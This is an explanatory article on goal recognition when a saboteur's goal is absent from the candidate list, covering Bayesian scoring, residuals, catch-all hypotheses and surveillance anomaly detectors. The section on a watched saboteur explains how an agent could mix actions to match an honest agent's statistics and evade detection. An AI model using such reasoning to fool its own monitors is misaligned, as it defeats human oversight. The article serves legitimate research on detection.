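# Recognizing an adversary's goal when it is not among the listed hypotheses

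## What goal recognition assumes and how a missing goal misleads it

Goal recognition means inferring an agent's goal from a sequence of its observed actions. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program, and the system or observer that infers the goal is called the recognizer. Research on the problem dates to the 1980s, and its applications include monitoring elderly people, detecting intrusions into computer networks, following traffic and helping robots work alongside people. Early recognizers match observations against a plan library, a stored collection of known ways of acting. Many later ones instead use a domain model, which describes the actions that exist, what they require and what they change. Planning software uses this model to work out how an agent would behave if it were pursuing each of several goals.

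A goal recognizer usually chooses from a list of candidate goals written in advance, also called the hypothesis set, and reports which one best fits the agent's behavior. This works well as long as the agent's real goal is on the list. A saboteur, meaning a team member who secretly pursues a goal harmful to the team, may well have a goal that nobody thought to list. That goal receives no score, however well it would explain the behavior, and the recognizer divides the probability among the wrong answers. The poor fit of those answers could serve as a warning, depending on how the scoring works.

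### The problem as researchers define it

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) defines a goal recognition problem by a domain model, an initial state, a set of possible goals and a sequence of observed actions. A state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. A goal is a set of facts that the agent wants to make true, and a plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal from the initial state.

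Their example uses lettered blocks on a table. The candidate goals are towers that spell RED, BED and SAD. The observer sees the agent take D off B and put it down, take E off A and stack it on D, then pick up R and stack it on E. The tower now reads RED, so the goal is clear. It is less clear if the observer misses the last action, because a tower with E on D is also the lower part of BED. If the agent really wants to spell BRED, which is not a candidate, it can begin with the same six actions. The recognizer will answer RED, and every observation will fit that answer until the agent picks up B.

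The definition of goal recognition excludes cases where the adversary's goal is not listed, because it requires that the set of possible goals "include a correct hidden goal". *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010), whose formulation much later work follows, also starts from a given set of goals and adds a prior, the probability of each goal before any observation. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) still describes a closed list of goals as the standard formulation, and adds that recognizing goals outside the list needs further tools.

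The assumption that the true goal is among the listed hypotheses is so ingrained that even a survey of the field's assumptions barely mentions it. In *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered (2021) reviewed work by the regular contributors to model-based goal recognition and found 20 distinct assumptions, many of them unstated. By default, the agent acts alone, has a single goal that never changes, is sensitive to costs, shares the recognizer's model of the world, and is either unaware of being watched or indifferent to it. The survey's table of which papers relax which assumptions has columns for noisy observations, several goals, changing goals and fallible observers, but none for a goal missing from the list. That possibility appears only near the end, as an example of an assumption that future researchers might add.

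### How a recognizer scores the candidates

Most recognizers that output probabilities use Bayes' rule. For a candidate goal G and observed actions O,

P(G | O) = P(O | G) · P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) · P(G′),

where the sum in the denominator runs over every goal on the list. P(G) is the prior. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gives to the actions that the recognizer observed. The result, P(G | O), is the posterior: the probability of the hypothesis after the observations, relative to the other hypotheses considered.

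The likelihood needs an account of how an agent with a given goal behaves. An earlier method by Ramírez and Geffner accepted a goal only if some optimal plan for it contained the observed actions, which left no room for detours. In their 2010 paper they show an agent crossing a grid of 11 by 11 cells toward one of six goals by a slightly wasteful route. The earlier method would have thrown out all six. Their replacement is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, which assumes that an agent takes cheaper routes to its goal with higher probability. In its step-by-step form, the probability of an action a is

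P(a | G) = exp(−β · c(a, G)) / Σ exp(−β · c(a′, G)),

where c(a, G) is the cost of reaching G by way of action a and the sum runs over all the actions open to the agent at that point. The number β is the confidence parameter. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), which applies the model to a person's movements one at a time, spells out the extremes: at β = 0 every action is equally likely whatever the goal, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best one.

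Ramírez and Geffner score the whole observed sequence at once. For each goal, they use a planner to find the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between these costs determines the likelihood. After six steps of the walk across the grid, the observed path costs about 3.17 more than the best alternative for one goal and about 0.83 more for another. With β set to 1, these differences give likelihoods of about 0.04 and 0.30. Neither is high, but with equal priors the method rates the second goal more than seven times as probable as the first.

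A missing goal is hard to detect from the posteriors because the denominator in Bayes' rule rescales the scores so that they add up to one. Dividing every likelihood on the list by a thousand would leave the posteriors unchanged. A posterior of 0.99 therefore means that one listed goal explains the behavior much better than the other listed goals do, but it may still explain the behavior badly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) makes the same criticism of how robots learn what people want. Even methods that track uncertainty carefully estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

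### A teammate with an unlisted goal

Suppose a recognizer watches a robot teammate in a warehouse. The recognizer's list has two goals with equal priors: A, restocking the packing station, and B, returning to the charger. The teammate is actually pursuing an unlisted goal, C, which is to shut off the sprinkler system. It has four possible actions at every step. Their probabilities under A, ranked from best to worst for an agent pursuing A, are 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. (The noisily rational model gives these numbers if β is 1 and the utilities of the three worse actions are about 1.25, 2.64 and 2.64 lower than that of the best one.) The action that leads toward C happens to be the second-ranked one at every step, so each observed action has probability 0.2 under A. Suppose each has probability 0.1 under B.

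Each step doubles the odds of A against B. After 10 steps the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the posterior of A is about 0.999. A recognizer that reports only this number will indicate that the teammate is almost certainly restocking the packing station.

The likelihoods, by contrast, show how well each hypothesis explains the behavior. A convenient measure is surprise, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to what happened, in units called nats. An action with probability 0.2 has a surprise of 1.61 nats. An agent that wanted A would usually take the first-ranked action, at 0.36 nats, and occasionally a less likely one, so its surprise would average 0.87 nats per step. The teammate's average is 0.74 nats higher. This excess surprise is called the residual, and it measures the part of the observed behavior that even the best-fitting candidate goal explains poorly.

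Under A, the surprise of a single step has a standard deviation of 0.86 nats, so the average over 10 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.27. The residual of 0.74 is therefore 2.7 standard deviations above zero. About 9 in 1,000 agents would get a residual at least this high by chance, according to an exact count of the possible sequences. A normal curve gives fewer than 4 in 1,000 because it leaves out the distribution's long upper tail. In a warehouse with 1,000 honest restocking trips a day, a threshold at this level would produce about nine false alarms daily. If the teammate continues in the same way, its residual will reach 3.8 standard deviations after 20 steps and 4.7 after 30, making chance a less likely explanation.

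The residual requires more accurate likelihoods than the posterior does. An error that inflates every likelihood equally leaves the ranking of goals unchanged but distorts the residual. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge one such approximation in their own model, which counts only the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one contains the observed actions, the model gives those actions a probability of one half, when it should be one quarter. A recognizer built to rank goals may need recalibration before anyone uses its residual as evidence of an unlisted goal.

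### Adding "some other goal" to the list

Another way to account for poor fit is to add a catch-all hypothesis to the list, meaning "some other goal", with its own prior and a broad likelihood. The idea comes from the philosophy of science, where the catch-all is the hypothesis that all the available theories are false. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* credits this definition to work by Shimony in 1970. The statistician George Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis. In a discussion that *The Bayesian “catch-all” factor* (2014) reproduces, his colleague Leonard Savage replied that adding "something else" to the list is "quite workable", provided one can tell oneself in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable.

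In the warehouse example, if the catch-all has a prior of 0.01 and A and B split the rest equally, and the catch-all gives each of the four actions a probability of 0.25, then each step multiplies the catch-all's odds relative to A by 0.25/0.2, or 1.25. Its posterior is about 0.16 after 10 steps, 0.64 after 20 and 0.94 after 30, so the catch-all does reveal the missing goal, but late. If the teammate wanted A, the typical step would favor A, and those odds would shrink to about 0.6 of their previous value per step on average.

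The prior matters less than one might fear. Making it ten times smaller delays the rise by about ten steps. The likelihood is another matter, as the posterior of the catch-all under different choices shows:

| Probability the catch-all gives each observed action | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
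| 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The catch-all gains on A only if it gives the observed actions a higher probability than A does, which here is 0.20. If the designer added a fifth action to the domain model, even a pointless one such as turning on the spot, and again spread the catch-all evenly, it would also give each action 0.20, and the observations would not favor either hypothesis. With ten actions, the catch-all would give each one 0.10, and its probability would fall toward zero as observations accumulated. Adding irrelevant actions therefore changes the result even though the teammate's behavior and the recognizer's model of A stay the same. A catch-all that gave actions known to be dangerous a higher probability, such as 0.30, would raise the alarm sooner, but its designer would already be starting to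 guess what the missing goal might be.

Nobody can calculate the right likelihood for "some other goal" without knowing which goals are missing and how common each is. In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) propose an "open-minded Bayesianism" that requires a catch-all hypothesis but characterizes it by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. It also allows new hypotheses to be added during the inquiry. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that this scheme loses ordinary Bayesian learning's guarantee of eventually merging with the true hypothesis when that hypothesis is available, and offers a repaired version that keeps a form of the guarantee. In practice, a catch-all only gives a recognizer that would otherwise fail silently a way to warn that the adversary's goal may be unlisted, and someone has to decide by judgment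 how sensitive that warning should be.

### Why more observations do not correct the mistake

One might hope that A's lead over B is an accident of a short record. Statistical theory gives little support to that hope. The measure it uses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution f and a hypothesis g, this is the average, over observations drawn from f, of ln(f/g): the extra surprise per observation that someone suffers by believing g when f is true. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a lecture text by the economist Annie Liang, derives the consequence for a learner who considers only A and B while the truth is C. After t observations, for large t, the posterior odds of A against B are roughly the prior odds multiplied by

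exp(t · [D(C‖B) − D(C‖A)]),

where D(C‖A) is the divergence of A from the truth and D(C‖B) that of B. Whichever hypothesis is closer to the truth wins, and its odds grow exponentially. In the warehouse the divergences are 1.61 for A and 2.30 for B, so the logarithm of the odds grows by 0.69 per step, which is the doubling found above. With the catch-all on the list, the closest hypothesis is no longer A. The even spread over four actions has a divergence of 1.39, and for that reason its posterior eventually takes over.

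A learner can become certain of a hypothesis that fits only slightly better than its rival. In one of Liang's examples, the truth produces two kinds of signal with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, hypothesis A assumes 4/5 and 1/5, and hypothesis B assumes 1/2 for each. Their divergences from the truth are close, about 0.049 nats for A and 0.057 for B. The learner still becomes certain of A, though it takes several hundred observations to reach odds of 99 to 1. In a more extreme example of hers, each signal is either a or b. The learner believes that a appears with a fixed probability q, strictly between 1/2 and 1, if A is true, and with probability 1 − q if B is true. The learner then sees only a. The record grows less and less probable under both hypotheses, yet the learner approaches certainty that A is true and that future signals will include b at the rate A predicts.

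*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives the general result. When the truth is not among the hypotheses, the posterior ends up confined to what Berk calls the asymptotic carrier, the set of hypotheses that diverge least from the truth among those to which the prior gives weight. If the set has more than one member, the posterior may keep shifting among them. For example, two listed goals that fit a saboteur's behavior equally badly could alternate indefinitely as the most probable goal.

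Goal recognition does not fit the conditions of this result well. Liang's simple version assumes finitely many hypotheses and observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to far richer sets of hypotheses, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by examples that the usual condition on the prior's support is not enough to guarantee it. Independence is harder to satisfy here because the actions in a plan depend on one another, as when an agent unlocks a door in order to walk through it. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) proves a similar theorem for dependent observations. It requires each hypothesis's log-likelihood per unit of time to settle to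 a limit and the prior to suit the process that generates the data, so no condition on the prior alone appears to be enough. All these theorems describe the long run, whereas a trip through a warehouse ends. They are best read as stating the direction in which a recognizer with an incomplete list drifts, though the worked example suggests that ten steps can be plenty for that drift to appear.

### Four reasons for a poor fit

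A residual shows that something is wrong with the recognizer's model of the agent, but not what. An unlisted goal is one of at least four possible explanations, and the other three could apply to an innocent agent.

The agent may be pursuing an unknown combination of known goals. Kaminka's *Agent-Centered Plan and Goal Recognition*, a research proposal on recognition by planning, treats this as a separate problem from recognizing novel goals, which the agent knows and the observer does not. An honest teammate might combine goals by restocking the packing station and charging its battery on the way, alternating between steps toward A and steps toward B. If a step toward A has probability 0.7 under A and a step toward B has probability 0.05, the teammate's average surprise under A is 1.68 nats, slightly more than the saboteur's 1.61. An observer who used only the residual would therefore rate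 the teammate as more suspicious than the saboteur.

An agent may also have a listed goal but an unfamiliar plan for reaching it. Elhadad and colleagues describe a person who can reach the grocery store by two equally short routes and always takes the one through a park. If this person sets out in the other direction, a recognizer that assumes only that people take short routes cannot determine whether the destination is the store or the workplace. One that has learned the habit correctly infers the workplace. In their simulation of this situation, recognizers trained on an agent's habitual routes identified the goal perfectly from the first 20 to 40 percent of the path. A recognizer that had learned good routes by trial and error scored only 0.3 to 0.5 on the F1 measure, where 1 is perfect. But learned habits can also mislead. If the park is closed and the person walks to the store the other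 way, a recognizer that has learned the habit will treat that route to the store as unlikely and infer the wrong goal.

The domain model may also be at fault. If a fallen pallet blocks an aisle that the recognizer's map shows as open, every teammate's detour looks irrational. Masters and Vered point out that researchers usually judge an agent's rationality by the observer's cost model rather than the agent's, so an agent that acts sensibly by its own model can look irrational. They also warn that "noise" in this literature can mean either recorded events that never happened, for instance because a sensor failed, or real behavior that was suboptimal; a residual can come from either.

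Further evidence can help separate these cases. An error in the map should affect every agent that passes the same spot. If an agent is pursuing a combination of known goals, each of its actions should make sense for one of them. An agent taking an unfamiliar route to a listed destination will still end up there, but the observer can confirm this only when it arrives. Behavior that none of these explanations fits is a better candidate for a new goal than the raw residual was.

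A robot can also make the opposite error and mistake a gap in its list of hypotheses for slight noise in the person's input. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from a person's behavior and take a low value as a sign that the robot's hypotheses are inadequate. This method can miss an unlisted objective that listed ones explain rather well, which they call a more fundamental limitation of their approach. They expect this to happen more often as the set of hypotheses becomes more expressive. A longer list of goals is less likely to omit the true one, but if it does, some wrong goal is more likely to fit well enough to hide the omission.

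### A saboteur who may know it is watched

So far the teammate has walked to the sprinklers without considering who might be watching. Masters and Vered describe three relations that researchers traditionally distinguish between agent and observer. In keyhole recognition, the agent is unaware of the observer or unaffected by it. In intended recognition, the agent tries to make its purpose clear, and in deceptive recognition, it tries to obscure its purpose or suggest a false one. Keyhole recognition is the default assumption, even in most research on deceptive planning, because that research studies how an agent can mislead an unsuspecting observer. In 2021, Masters and Vered knew of no deceptive framework based on goal recognition in which the observer was not naive.

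The theorems above assume that the agent's behavior doesn't depend on what the recognizer concludes. A saboteur that knows or guesses how the recognizer works can break this assumption by choosing its actions with the resulting score in mind.

In the warehouse example, the noisily rational model expects a teammate that wants A to take something other than the best action 30 percent of the time, which gives a saboteur room to hide. Suppose the saboteur walks toward the sprinklers on 41 steps out of 100 and takes A's best action on the other 59. Its average surprise is then 0.87 nats, exactly what is expected under A, so the residual is zero and the catch-all shrinks as it would for an honest agent. Counting second-ranked actions would still expose the saboteur, because it takes 41 in 100 steps, while about 20 are expected under A, with a standard deviation of 4. The saboteur could avoid this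 by taking only 20 and adding a few of the rarer blunders. No test based on how often each kind of action occurs could then tell it from an honest teammate, though a test of where the odd steps led still might. If the ordinary steps do not undo its progress, the sabotage takes five times as long as it would without the disguise.

The designer can reduce this leeway by assuming a higher β, so that the model assigns lower probability to departures from the best action. Honest but clumsy teammates will then set off more false alarms.

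## A surveillance system that flags movement matching no known normal plan

A recognizer can look for an unlisted goal without scoring any goals, by comparing an agent's behavior with a library of normal plans and raising an alarm when none of them accounts for it. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka (2014) describe a surveillance system that works this way in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*.

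They call this approach anomalous plan recognition. Its counterpart, suspicious plan recognition, uses a library that includes harmful plans, such as leaving a suitcase behind in a crowded area, and raises an alarm when the behavior matches one of them. This requires determining which known plan is the preferred explanation, usually the most probable one. Anomalous plan recognition only checks whether any normal plan explains the observations, so the relative probabilities of the explanations don't matter.

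Only anomalous plan recognition can catch a saboteur whose goal nobody listed. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka consider it the natural choice for places like airport terminals, where there are few recorded attacks to learn from and nobody can list in advance the ways an attacker might behave. It also avoids the rescaling in Bayes' rule that hides a missing goal, because it does not compare explanations with one another. But the designer has to supply every normal plan, and any omission causes false alarms about innocent people, rather than letting a saboteur through as an omission from a list of harmful goals would. Detectors trained on the normal behavior of language-model agents have the same tradeoff.

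The system combines both approaches. A fast matcher first discards every plan that the observations rule out. If no plans are left, the system labels the behavior anomalous. Otherwise it ranks the remaining plans by their expected harm to the observer, and labels the behavior suspicious if the highest expected harm reaches a threshold.

### How the matcher rules out explanations

The matcher is symbolic, meaning it accepts or rejects each explanation without giving it a probability. Avrahami-Zilberbrand's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Hybrid Algorithms for Plan Recognition* (2009), describes the procedure. The plan library is a hierarchy in which plans divide into steps and steps into smaller steps. One kind of link connects each plan to its parts, and another gives their order. Each step also has conditions on what an observer should see while the agent carries it out.

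One example in the thesis is a robot soccer player that can defend, attack or score. A decision tree tests the features of each observation one at a time: whether the player has the ball, whether the opponent's goal is visible, and how far away the other players are. The end of each branch points to the steps that fit those features, so the matcher does not have to compare the observation with every step in the library.

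The matcher then tags each fitting step with the current time, t, if the step also makes sense given what came before. A step passes this test if it was already tagged at time t − 1, which means the player is still carrying it out, or if it comes directly after a step that was. It also passes if it is the first step of a plan, because a player can abandon one plan and begin another at any moment. The matcher applies the same test to the plan that contains the step, then to the plan that contains that one, and so on to the top of the hierarchy. If the test fails at any level, the matcher deletes all the tags it placed on the way up.

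Suppose the first observation shows the player moving into position, a step that appears in four places in the library. In one place, the step should follow clearing or approaching the ball. The player has done neither, so the matcher rejects it. In another, it is the first step of scoring. The matcher tags the step there but removes the tag when it reaches the scoring plan above, because scoring should follow an attack and there has been none. The two remaining explanations are that the player is beginning to defend or beginning to attack. If no explanation had remained, the system would have declared an anomaly.

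This takes little computation. The work for each observation grows at most with the number of steps that match it times the depth of the library, and the matcher does not determine which surviving explanation is best.

Avrahami-Zilberbrand adds several refinements that the surveillance system needs. Steps can have minimum and maximum durations, which distinguish a passenger who stands near the check-in desks for a few minutes from a guard who stands there for hours. The matcher can tolerate missing observations and allow an agent to interrupt one plan, carry out part of another and return to where it left off. A matcher with this last refinement and both plans in its library would not flag the honest warehouse robot that charges its battery on the way to the packing station. But every such allowance increases the number of action sequences that count as normal, including some that a saboteur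 could use.

For surveillance, a learning program builds the library from examples of normal walks. It divides the floor into squares and stores each walk as a sequence of squares. A person who turns around and retraces a normal path crosses only familiar squares, but in an order that no stored walk contains, so the matcher can still flag the movement.

### Ranking explanations by expected cost

Some dangerous behavior looks normal. Passengers often put their bags down, so a library of normal plans has to include this step, and the matcher will accept it. Ranking the accepted explanations by probability does not help much, because the harmless explanation is usually more common. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka instead multiply each explanation's probability by the harm the observer would suffer if it were true.

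They illustrate this with a passenger who walks through an airport, stops and bends down. The observer cannot see whether the passenger is carrying anything, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. A passenger who has stopped with a bag puts it down with probability 0.2, and one who has stopped without a bag picks something up with probability 0.3. The joint probabilities are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for putting a bag down and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for picking something up. Rescaled to add to one, they become 0.4 and 0.6.

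Picking something up is therefore the more probable explanation. But in this example, putting a bag down has a cost of 10, because the passenger might walk away from it, and picking something up has a cost of zero. The expected costs are 0.4 × 10 = 4 and 0.6 × 0 = 0, so putting a bag down ranks first even though it is less probable. In a longer version of the example, the passenger then walks on. The most probable explanation is that the passenger is now carrying something, but the explanation ranked first by expected cost is that the passenger has left a bag behind.

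Since the alternative has zero cost here, putting a bag down would rank first even if its probability were 0.001. The threshold keeps the system from raising an alarm every time someone ties a shoelace. With a threshold of 3, for instance, the probability of putting a bag down would have to reach 0.3 to trigger an alarm.

Probability can also change the ranking when both explanations involve a loss for the observer. The paper compares its method with an earlier program for simulated air combat, which always assumed the worst about an ambiguous turn by the enemy. Suppose a timid opponent flees with probability 0.7 and attacks with probability 0.3. If the observer would lose 10 from an attack and nothing from flight, attack ranks first, with an expected loss of 3. If the observer would lose 10 either way, flight ranks first, with an expected loss of 7 compared with 3 for attack.

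Ranking by cost makes rare plans harder to overlook, but it cannot find unlisted ones, because a plan outside the library has neither a probability nor a cost. Detecting an unlisted goal therefore depends entirely on the matcher.

### Tests on walkers and boats

The first tests of the matcher used CAVIAR, a public collection of surveillance videos with each walker's position marked by hand. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka chose three walks: a curved path they defined as normal, a similar path that curves differently toward the end, and the normal path followed by a U-turn. They simulated 100 versions of each by adding random errors like those of a camera tracking system, with a standard deviation of 8 cm in each direction. They built the library from 100 noisy versions of the normal path, on a grid of squares 55 cm wide.

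The size of the squares determines how closely a new walk has to resemble an old one. Someone who strays slightly from a stored path sets off a false alarm if the squares are too small, while overly large squares cause walks that are not really similar to match. A tolerance setting allows finer control by extending each square a few centimeters into its neighbors, so a point near a border matches the squares on both sides.

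At tolerances from 11 to 15 cm, the system flagged every abnormal walk (perfect recall) and no normal ones (perfect precision). At lower tolerances it also flagged some normal walks, and at higher tolerances it began to miss abnormal ones.

These scores don't account for when the alarm came. On the path with the different curve, the average alarm at tolerances up to about 12 cm came before the walker had left the normal route, yet such early alarms still count as correct detections. Timing was best at 16 cm, just outside the range with perfect scores. At that tolerance, 1 percent of alarms came too early and 1 percent came too late, after the walk had ended. For the U-turn, at a tolerance of 15 cm, the system took about 2.5 seconds after the turn to flag every walker.

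Avrahami-Zilberbrand's thesis reports a similar tradeoff for time. In one video a person stands still for 7.8 seconds, which served as the longest normal wait in the test. The learning program could not learn durations, so this limit had to be added to the library by hand. With at least 0.6 seconds of leeway, the system raised no false alarms and detected an overlong wait after about a second. With more than 6 seconds of leeway, it began to miss such waits, and as the leeway grew further it missed them all.

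The CAVIAR results show that the method works in principle, but they probably understate its difficulty. All the normal walks were noisy versions of a single walk by one person. The researchers also had abnormal walks to test on, so they could see which tolerance worked best. A designer worried about an unlisted goal has no examples of the saboteur's behavior, and so can measure only how often a given tolerance causes false alarms.

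The main test on data from AVNET, a consortium funded by the Israeli government to develop technology for detecting suspicious activity, measured false alarms. It used 164 normal paths recorded by a commercial tracking system, split into ten groups, and compared each group with a library built from the other nine. Four paths caused false alarms. The average rate over the ten groups was 2.375 percent, though with so few false alarms the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 6 percent. The AVNET tests of detection were much smaller. The system correctly flagged one U-turn and one person who stood still for a long time, which is too little to estimate how many saboteurs it would miss.

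In *Maritime Threat Detection using Plan Recognition*, Auslander, Gupta and Aha (2012) tested the same principle on simulated boats on the Potomac River. Their recognizers predict how a boat would behave under each plan in a library and raise an alarm when no plan remains consistent with what the boat does. One recognizer first checks whether replanning from the boat's current position explains a deviation, since the boat may have left its route just to avoid a collision. They compared the recognizers with a probabilistic method that had information about how boats behave near docks but not about their intended routes.

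In one scenario, a ferry that normally returned to its home dock went to a different one. The method without routes never detected this, because the ferry was sailing and docking in the usual way. The two plan recognizers labeled 93 and 98 percent of the anomalous moments correctly, and took an average of 118 and 27 seconds to raise the alarm. The method without routes was faster when a motorboat ignored the rules for avoiding a collision, taking 11 seconds compared with 65 and 90 for the plan recognizers. Knowing the normal plans helps most when each action looks ordinary and only the destination is wrong, as may be the case with a saboteur. But these results come from ten runs of each scenario, with at most four boats on the river at once.

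### How many alarms would be genuine

With a false-alarm rate of 2.375 percent, most alarms are false if saboteurs are rare. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is a saboteur and that the system catches every one of them. Among 100,000 people, the 100 saboteurs cause 100 alarms, and the other 99,900 people cause about 2,373. Only 100 of the 2,473 alarms are genuine, or about one in 25, and the share is lower still if the system misses some saboteurs. Over the plausible range of false-alarm rates, the share when every saboteur is caught runs from about one in 8 to one in 60.

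Axelsson (2000) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluding that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. For half of the alarms to be genuine in the example above, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent. Confirming with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 normal paths, even if none of them set off a false alarm, and AVNET had 164.

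These rates are harder to measure outside the laboratory. In an official French evaluation of automated video surveillance, available from the government site Vie publique, performance varied widely between operators and uses and depended on calibration. The evaluators had trouble counting missed cases and sometimes could not easily tell a correct alarm from a false one.

A system in which only one alarm in 25 is genuine can still be useful if an alarm only prompts a guard to look more closely at a camera, because finding a saboteur may justify 24 unnecessary looks. That rate is not acceptable if an alarm leads to an arrest.

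### Combining evidence from many events

Waiting for more evidence can reduce false alarms. According to *BeSTAD* (2025), traditional methods for finding abnormal movement mainly look for outliers within individual trajectories. But a saboteur may repeat odd behavior that an innocent person might show only once.

Suppose the system watches each person on ten occasions and reports only those it flags at least three times. If false alarms are independent and occur 2.375 percent of the time, about 0.14 percent of innocent people will be reported. A saboteur who behaves abnormally enough to be flagged half the time has about a 95 percent chance of being reported. With one saboteur per 1,000 people, two in five reports will identify a saboteur.

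This depends heavily on false alarms being independent of one another. Suppose that one innocent person in 100 has a harmless habit that the library lacks, such as a courier whose route crosses the terminal the wrong way, and that the system flags these people half the time too. Then only about one report in 12 is genuine. Waiting longer does not help, because the couriers' alarms accumulate as fast as the saboteur's.

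Even within a single trip, one odd observation is likely to resemble the next. In *Context-driven Behaviour Monitoring & Anomaly Detection*, the British research collaboration UDRC varied how long a movement had to look abnormal before a detector flagged it. Raising the minimum from 15 to 75 seconds reduced the false-alarm rate only from 19 to 11 percent.

Other people's behavior can explain some of these cases. In her thesis, Avrahami-Zilberbrand considers two friends in a security line. One goes to the restroom and then rejoins the other, skipping the queue. A system that tracks each person separately may flag this as abnormal, but one that records that the two arrived together can dismiss the flag.

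*Detection of Suspicious Behavior from a Sparse Set of Multiagent Interactions* (Kaluža, Kaminka and Tambe, 2012) presents a more elaborate way of combining events. It examines how airport passengers behave when they come near a uniformed officer. A passenger who turns away once may have forgotten something, but one who turns away from every officer may be avoiding them. The system estimates the probability that each encounter is suspicious by comparing it with two models, one trained on ordinary passengers and the other on suspicious ones.

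It then adds up the evidence in a way that depends on the passenger's history. In one of the authors' examples, a full U-turn in front of an officer counts as 1, and a half-turn on its own would count as 0.5. If the half-turn comes after the U-turn, it also counts as 1, giving a total of 2 instead of 1.5. The general formula for the amount that an event adds is

α · n^(s/β),

where s is the estimated probability that the event is suspicious, n is the number of suspicious events so far, including this one, and α and β are constants fitted to data. (This β has nothing to do with the confidence parameter.) If α is 1 and both s and β are 0.9, the first three suspicious events add 1, 2 and 3. Normal encounters reduce the total, but more slowly for a passenger with more suspicious events on record.

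The researchers tested this method against four others in an airport simulation with 100 people, including ten officers and one suspicious passenger trying to avoid them. They ran it 30 times, then adjusted the data so that 20 percent of the passengers were suspicious. Their precision figures therefore do not apply to an airport where suspects are rare. The last two columns below show the corresponding false-alarm rates and the share of alarms that would be genuine if one passenger in 1,000 were suspicious.

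| Method of combining events | Recall | Precision in the test | False-alarm rate | Genuine alarms at 1 suspect in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the suspicious events | 0.619 | 0.464 | 17.9% | 1 in 290 |
| Treat events as independent (naive Bayes) | 0.857 | 0.581 | 15.4% | 1 in 181 |
| Model hidden intentions (hidden Markov models) | 0.600 | 0.706 | 6.2% | 1 in 105 |
| Add up expected costs | 0.857 | 0.720 | 8.3% | 1 in 98 |
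| Add up costs that depend on history | 0.905 | 0.905 | 2.4% | 1 in 27 |

The new method is clearly the best of the five, but combining events did not solve the base-rate problem in this test. Its false-alarm rate is about the same as AVNET's for single paths, although the two tests differ too much to compare directly. The sample was also small. There were at most 30 suspects, so the adjusted data contained at most about 120 ordinary passengers, and the method wrongly flagged no more than about three of them. When the threshold was low enough to catch every suspect, the method also flagged 21.7 percent of ordinary passengers, and at that rate about one alarm in 218 would be genuine.

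More observations did help. Kaluža and colleagues also simulated drivers, some of whom zigzagged dangerously between two lanes. They scored each method on the F-measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The new method scored 0.63 with 25 observations of each driver, 0.90 with 75, and 1 with 125. The method that adds up fixed costs scored 0.54, 0.80 and 0.95. In the airport, doubling the number of officers from five to ten raised the new method's score by 15 percent, because suspects had more encounters to avoid.

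This approach is appealing for detecting a saboteur with an unlisted goal because it requires no knowledge of the suspect's plan. A smuggler and a bomber, for example, may both avoid the police. But someone still has to decide in advance which events are informative and train a model on examples of them. The simulated suspects avoided officers because Kaluža and colleagues programmed them to. The researchers acknowledge that a highly trained adversary might behave normally near officers, but argue that most people under that much stress would not.

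### Degrees of abnormality and adversaries who adapt

The matcher outputs only yes or no, which makes it hard to decide which alarms to investigate first. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka point out that in suspicious plan recognition a closer match gives more confidence in the alarm, but that there is no universally accepted way to measure how badly behavior fails to match a library. A residual is one candidate, but it needs probabilities that the symbolic matcher does not have. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka also mention the simpler option of checking the behavior against several libraries separately. For example, if the libraries had different tolerances, a walk that matched none of them would be more abnormal than one that failed to match only the strictest.

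They also assume keyhole recognition, meaning that the agent does not adapt to being watched. But a saboteur who knows which paths are normal can follow them. If the sabotage requires no unusual movement, as when a cleaner tampers with equipment on the usual round, comparing movement with a library of normal paths will not detect it at any tolerance. Adding features, such as what the person touches, would help only if the saboteur could not make those look normal too.

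Dropping this assumption makes the problem much harder, because the adversary may be acting normal on purpose. According to the paper, innocent-looking behavior then no longer rules anything out, so the recognizer can discard far fewer explanations. The paper cites one attempt from 2012 to treat the problem as a game between the observer and the observed. That game can be solved efficiently, but it leaves out matching observations to plans.

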